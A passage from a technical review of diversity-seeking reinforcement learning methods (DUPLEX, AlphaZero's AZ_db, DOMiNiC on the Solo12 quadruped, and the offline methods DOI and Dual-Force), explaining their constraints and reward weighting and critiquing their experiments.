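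DUPLEX makes two changes to the predictions. The first modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm it builds on. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two value estimates, because a policy will exploit any overestimate. DUPLEX keeps that rule for rewards but averages the two estimates of the successor features, because an underestimate distorts the distance between policies as much as an overestimate does.

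The second change adds the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, to the predicted features. As written, the formula adds the same amount to every feature, so two policies with identical average features but different amounts of randomness would count as different. For example, if there are four features and the entropy terms differ by 0.5, the distance between the policies is √(4 · 0.25) = 1. Some of the measured diversity could come from these differences in randomness.

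In the contexts used for training, only DUPLEX achieved both good returns and diversity. DOMiNO and USFA, an existing method for learning successor features across many tasks, achieved neither. When Leon and colleagues added the entropy term to USFA alone, its returns improved greatly. DOMiNO's failure may therefore have come from poor feature predictions rather than from how it balances the two rewards. Giving DOMiNO the same predictions would be the fairest comparison.

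The final test used contexts outside the training range. Gravity was 3 or 24, and the body had to stay below 0.6 for Walker2D or 0.2 for the ant, compared with training minimums of 0.8 and 0.35. DUPLEX did better than UVFA, a method that predicts values for many tasks without seeking diversity. DOMiNO was excluded because it had already failed in training, so the test doesn't show whether its policies adapt to new gravities. It did well with changed gravity in Grillotti and colleagues' tests, but there it had to learn only one context and could then try each policy.

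DUPLEX also receives the new gravity and height limit as inputs. A robot with a broken leg seldom gets a description of what has changed, so adapting with these inputs is easier than choosing between policies by trial.

With 20 policies, one DUPLEX update took about 57 milliseconds, compared with 56 for DOMiNO and 41 for ordinary SAC. Leon and colleagues leave open whether sets of more than 20 policies would still be meaningfully diverse, and they have no way of choosing how far a particular policy should differ from the rest.

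### Chess without a threshold

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, applied DOMiNO's diversity reward to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess by playing against itself. The resulting team, AZ_db, has no near-optimality constraint and no adaptive multiplier. Each player receives

r = λ · r_e + (1 − λ) · r_d

where r_e is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), r_d is the Van der Waals reward and λ is a fixed weight. All players share the same λ except player 0, which has λ = 1 and so plays only to win. This is the fixed-weight scheme that the DOMiNO paper criticises, with the target distance ℓ₀ to limit the damage.

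The chess paper doesn't attribute the missing constraint to a problem with returns, but requiring a fixed fraction of the best return would make little sense here. When a player faces a copy of itself, its wins and losses cancel out, so its average result is 0 however well it plays. A threshold of 90% of 0 is also 0, and even a beginner would meet it. A constraint would need a different measure of quality, such as results against a fixed opponent.

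The features are the positions of the pieces and the castling rights, so two players are far apart if their pieces tend to stand on different squares. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Zahavy and colleagues also built diversity into this search. The search adds up the diversity rewards along each continuation and, at the end of the continuation, combines a prediction of the game's result with a prediction of future diversity. A player can therefore choose a move because it leads to unusual positions later.

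The players differed in which side they castled on, in their pawn structures and in the moves they preferred in common openings. The best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. The team was 50 points stronger when a selection procedure chose which player to use, because different players specialised in different openings. Under the standard Elo formula, a 30-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 54%, and a 50-point advantage to about 57%.

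AZ_db also did significantly better than AlphaZero on five sets of puzzles chosen to be hard for computers. One measure counts a puzzle as solved if any player in the team solves it. This shows what the team can find, but it requires knowing the answer in advance. The selection procedures are more practical because they choose a move without using the solution.

Diversity rewards account for only part of the gain from having a team. Zahavy and colleagues also saw a benefit from combining players trained with different random seeds, although more diverse teams solved more puzzles than more uniform ones. Player 0, which received no diversity reward, still did better on the puzzles than AlphaZero. Sharing a network with players that seek out unusual positions seems to have helped it, whereas the concern with DOMiNO is that sharing holds back the reference policy. These results support the diversity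 reward and the shared network, but they aren't evidence for the Lagrange multiplier because the chess program doesn't have one.

### Separate thresholds on a walking robot

A designer of a real robot cares about more than whether it finishes the task. It also shouldn't strain its motors or hit things with its body. With a single total reward and an α of 0.8, a policy could lose its whole 20% on the part of the reward that protects the hardware. Cheng and colleagues therefore divided the reward into groups and gave each its own threshold. Their method, DOMiNiC, solves

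maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ)

subject to dᵢ · r_j ≥ α_j v_j for every policy i and reward group j

They tested it on Solo12, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints and an open-source design. The robot had six seconds to get past boxes and reach a target position and direction. The rewards fell into three groups:

- The task reward depends on how close the robot is to the target. It applies only in the last second, so the robot is free to choose its route.
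- The "regularizer" reward discourages jerky actions, high motor torques, tilting, stalling and contact with anything but the feet.
- The style reward encourages the robot to face the target, move towards it and keep its joints near their default angles. None of this is essential.

The reference values v_j come from one expert trained on all three groups together. The rewards are never negative, so this expert meets every threshold. If each v_j came from an expert trained on one group alone, it might be impossible to meet all three thresholds at the same time.

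Each policy has a bounded multiplier for each of the three groups (task, regularizer and style), and the weight on diversity is one minus the largest multiplier. One failing group is therefore enough to hold diversity back. If the three weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, diversity gets 0.2, however well the policy does on task and style. These four weights add up to 1.2, so unlike in DOMiNO, the combined reward is not an average of its parts.

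The printed loss for the multipliers has the wrong sign for this arrangement, because minimising it would lower a group's weight when the policy fails that group's threshold. The sign is correct for an earlier formula in the paper, where the multiplier weights diversity, so the error probably comes from switching between the two conventions.

Cheng and colleagues also left out the diversity reward for the first 800 of 2000 training iterations, until all policies were nearly as good as the expert. For each policy, they switched off a fixed, random selection of units in the shared network, which gives the policies some separate capacity and makes them less likely to interfere with each other. Training used 4096 simulated robots in parallel and took about three hours on one graphics card.

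In simulation, the robots reached a target behind a box 1.4 metres wide and 0.2 metres high, with ratios of 0.9 for the task, 0.8 for the regularizer and 0.7 for style. All the policies took the shortest path when the target distance ℓ₀ was small, jumping onto the box and down again, but some went round it when ℓ₀ was large. The feature in this experiment was the direction of travel relative to the body, which rewards approaching the target forwards, sideways or at an angle.

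A second experiment used body velocity and joint angles as features and tried ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each group, combined with four target distances ℓ₀. In general, the ratios controlled the returns and ℓ₀ controlled the diversity, as on DOMiNO's standing task. Lower ratios also gave more diversity in all three of the paper's plots, which cover seven of the 27 combinations of ratios.

DOMiNO's walker, by contrast, sometimes became less diverse under a looser threshold. Solo12's long warm-up may explain the difference. Its policies could already do the task when the diversity reward began, so they were less likely to settle into a clumsy movement early on. But the robot, the features and the learning algorithm also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

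The three groups couldn't be controlled entirely independently. Meeting the task and regularizer thresholds forced the policies to score higher on style than the style threshold required, so a loose style ratio didn't always give them more freedom.

The regularizer was the hardest group to control. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because its reward multiplies five terms together. If each term is 0.9, the product is only 0.59, so small changes in several terms at once can move the policy far past its threshold. Adding the terms would avoid this, but a good score on one could then compensate for a bad score on another.

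For the test on the real robot, the researchers trained the policies with the repulsive reward and randomly varied mass, friction, pushes and sensor noise. Some policies jumped onto the 0.18-metre-high box, and others went round it on the left or the right. The policy closest to the expert never took a detour. This is good evidence that the varied behaviours didn't merely depend on errors in the simulator.

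However, the paper describes the behaviours without giving success rates. The robot also relied on a motion-capture system to track its position 100 times a second, and the program was given the box's location in advance. The experiment shows that the policies can work on hardware, but not how reliably, or whether they would cope with an obstacle that the robot had to detect itself.

### Limiting the distance from an expert

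All these methods need to try out each new policy, which is slow and risky on a robot. In *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023) learned diverse policies from recordings alone. They assumed access to a large dataset with the states and actions of many behaviours and a small one with states visited by an expert. Neither dataset has to contain rewards, so the method cannot set a threshold on return.

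Their method, Diverse Offline Imitation (DOI), limits how far each policy may depart from the expert:

Σ d(s) · ln(d(s)/d_E(s)) ≤ ε

Here d(s) is the fraction of time the policy spends in state s, and d_E(s) is the same fraction for the expert. The left-hand side is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is 0 when the two fractions match in every state and infinite if the policy visits a state that the expert never visits. A larger ε allows more diversity.

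This limit restricts divergence from the expert's behaviour rather than return. It can exclude a solution better than the expert's because the expert never used it, and it can admit a policy that achieves nothing. Suppose a policy spends all its time in a part of the expert's behaviour that takes up a fraction p of the expert's time, and divides its time there as the expert does. Its divergence is −ln p. With ε = 4, the loosest limit in the experiments, p can be as low as 1.8%, so a robot that stands in a doorway forever satisfies the constraint if the expert spends 2% of an episode passing through it. With ε = 1, p must be at least 37%.

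DOI rewards diversity using a classifier like DIAYN's. As in DOMiNO, each policy has a bounded multiplier. In DOI, this multiplier shifts weight from the classifier's reward to imitation when the divergence exceeds ε.

### Estimating a policy's behaviour without running it

The difficulty is to find out what a new policy would do without letting it act. DOI solves this by reweighting the recordings. For each recorded state-action pair, it estimates the ratio

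η(s, a) = d(s, a)/d_O(s, a)

where d_O is the occupancy measure of the recordings. If a policy would make a certain move twice as often as it appears in the data, that move has a ratio of 2.

The ratios come from a value function V, which predicts future reward. For each recorded step, the algorithm calculates how much better the step turned out than V predicted:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

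The ratio is then e^δ divided by the average of e^δ over all the recordings. This formula is the exact solution when the policy maximises its reward minus the KL divergence from the recorded behaviour, and V minimises the matching dual problem. The penalty for leaving the recorded behaviour makes this calculation possible.

For example, suppose half of the recorded steps go left round a box and half go right. If δ is ln 3 for the left steps and 0 for the right steps, e^δ is 3 and 1, with an average of 2. Dividing by that average gives ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, so the new policy would go left 75% of the time. A feature that is 1 for left and 0 for right would average (1.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0)/2 = 0.75 under the new policy.

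The same ratios give the divergence from the expert. If the expert goes left 90% of the time, its ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the divergence is 0.75 · ln(1.5/1.8) + 0.25 · ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.09. The policy network learns by imitating the recorded actions, with each left step weighted three times as heavily as each right step. The classifier also trains on the reweighted data, so every part of the method can run without new interaction.

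Reweighting the recordings can't show whether going under the box works if nobody recorded a robot doing it. The recordings also have to cover the states that the expert visits. Vlastelica and colleagues compare actions as well as states, using an expert policy recovered from the data, to make the estimate simpler and more stable. As a result, a policy that reaches the expert's states with different actions counts as less similar to the expert than it would under the original limit.

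Vlastelica and colleagues tested DOI on recordings of a simulated Solo12 quadruped. More than half of the walking data came from random actions, and 1/160 came from expert trajectories. Over three random seeds, raising ε from 0 to 4 increased the distance between the policies' successor features. The policies walked at different body heights while keeping a forward speed close to the expert's. Without the classifier's reward, the policies became nearly identical. Vlastelica and colleagues also report that policies trained with DOI transferred well to the real robot.

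On four standard simulated bodies, a larger ε usually produced more diversity and lower returns. Several policies for the ant came close to the expert's return, while even a little diversity lowered Walker2D's return a lot. Vlastelica and colleagues suggest that this is because few policies give Walker2D a stable gait. The same ε can therefore lower returns by very different amounts on different bodies, which α is meant to prevent.

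In an obstacle test, the recordings showed a robot passing a box 0.2 metres high by climbing over it or going round it to the left or right. A single policy trained to imitate all the recordings tended to climb, and it got stuck in front of boxes at least 0.3 metres high. One of DOI's policies always went left and reached the target even when the box was 0.6 metres high. Others were less robust, so someone still has to choose the right policy. The test also provides little evidence about whether DOI can find new solutions, because the recordings came from Cheng and colleagues' method and already contained all three routes.

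### Dual-Force and the return of successor features

DOI's classifier tended to give every policy the same probability, so Vlastelica and colleagues added a bonus for states on which several classifiers disagreed. They warn that this bonus can quickly lose its effect without new data. In Dual-Force, Kolev and colleagues replaced the classifier with DOMiNO's Van der Waals reward, using the ratios η to estimate the policies' average features.

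They also changed the constraint. Dual-Force limits

−E[ln(d_E(s)/d_O(s))] + KL(d(s, a) ‖ d_O(s, a))

where E is the average over the policy's own visits. The first term favours states that are more common for the expert than in the recordings. The second penalises departures from the recordings as a whole. Their sum is never smaller than the divergence from the expert's states, so a policy that keeps it below ε also satisfies the original limit. Unlike DOI, Dual-Force doesn't tie the policy to the actions of one recovered expert.

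A second problem was that the reward kept changing, typically after the value function had taken only one training step. If the value function's predictions lag behind the current reward, the ratios are wrong, and so are the features, the constraint and the policy that depend on them.

Kolev and colleagues deal with this by giving the value function and the policy a short code that describes the current reward. A separate network, trained beforehand on 87 varied reward functions, computes the code from a sample of states and their rewards. The value function can then treat each new reward as a different task instead of overwriting what it learned for the last one. Storing the codes also lets them recall policies from earlier in training, so the number of policies isn't fixed in advance.

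Dual-Force was tested on a simulated Solo12 quadruped, with an ε of 4 for walking and 1 for getting past a box. In the walking task, the features were the joint positions, and the policies fell into three clear clusters that matched the low, middle and high body heights in the recordings. Dual-Force optimised only three sets of ratios at a time, so recalling more codes from training gave more policies in this task, but these still showed just three main ways of walking.

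In the box task, Kolev and colleagues added fences 0.6 metres high that blocked the left side, the right side or both. Several policies did better than the policy trained to imitate the expert when one side was blocked, but the best ones only matched it when both were. A varied set helps here if one of its policies takes a route still open, which agrees with SMERL's theory about obstacles that a policy can avoid.

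These results include only policies that reached at least 50% of the expert's return. To find these, Kolev and colleagues ran each policy 30 times in the simulator and scored it with a reward that the learning algorithm never saw. In effect, this restored a return threshold after training, with α = 0.5. The limit on divergence can't replace this check, as the example of the robot in the doorway shows. Someone with only recordings and no rewards would have to judge the policies another way, and someone with a real robot would have to run the policies on it.

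Dual-Force is also hard to compare directly with DOI. It follows DOI's experimental set-up, but the expert supplied 20% of its walking data (about 249,000 steps, alongside 996,000 others) and 47% of its data for the box task. If the two papers count in the same way, Dual-Force had a far larger share of expert data than the 1/160 in DOI's walking test. Its robustness results also use the imitation policy as the baseline instead of DOI. Avoiding a classifier is a sensible change, and the clusters show that the distance reward can work without new interaction, but measuring how much Dual-Force improves on DOI would require testing both on the same recordings.
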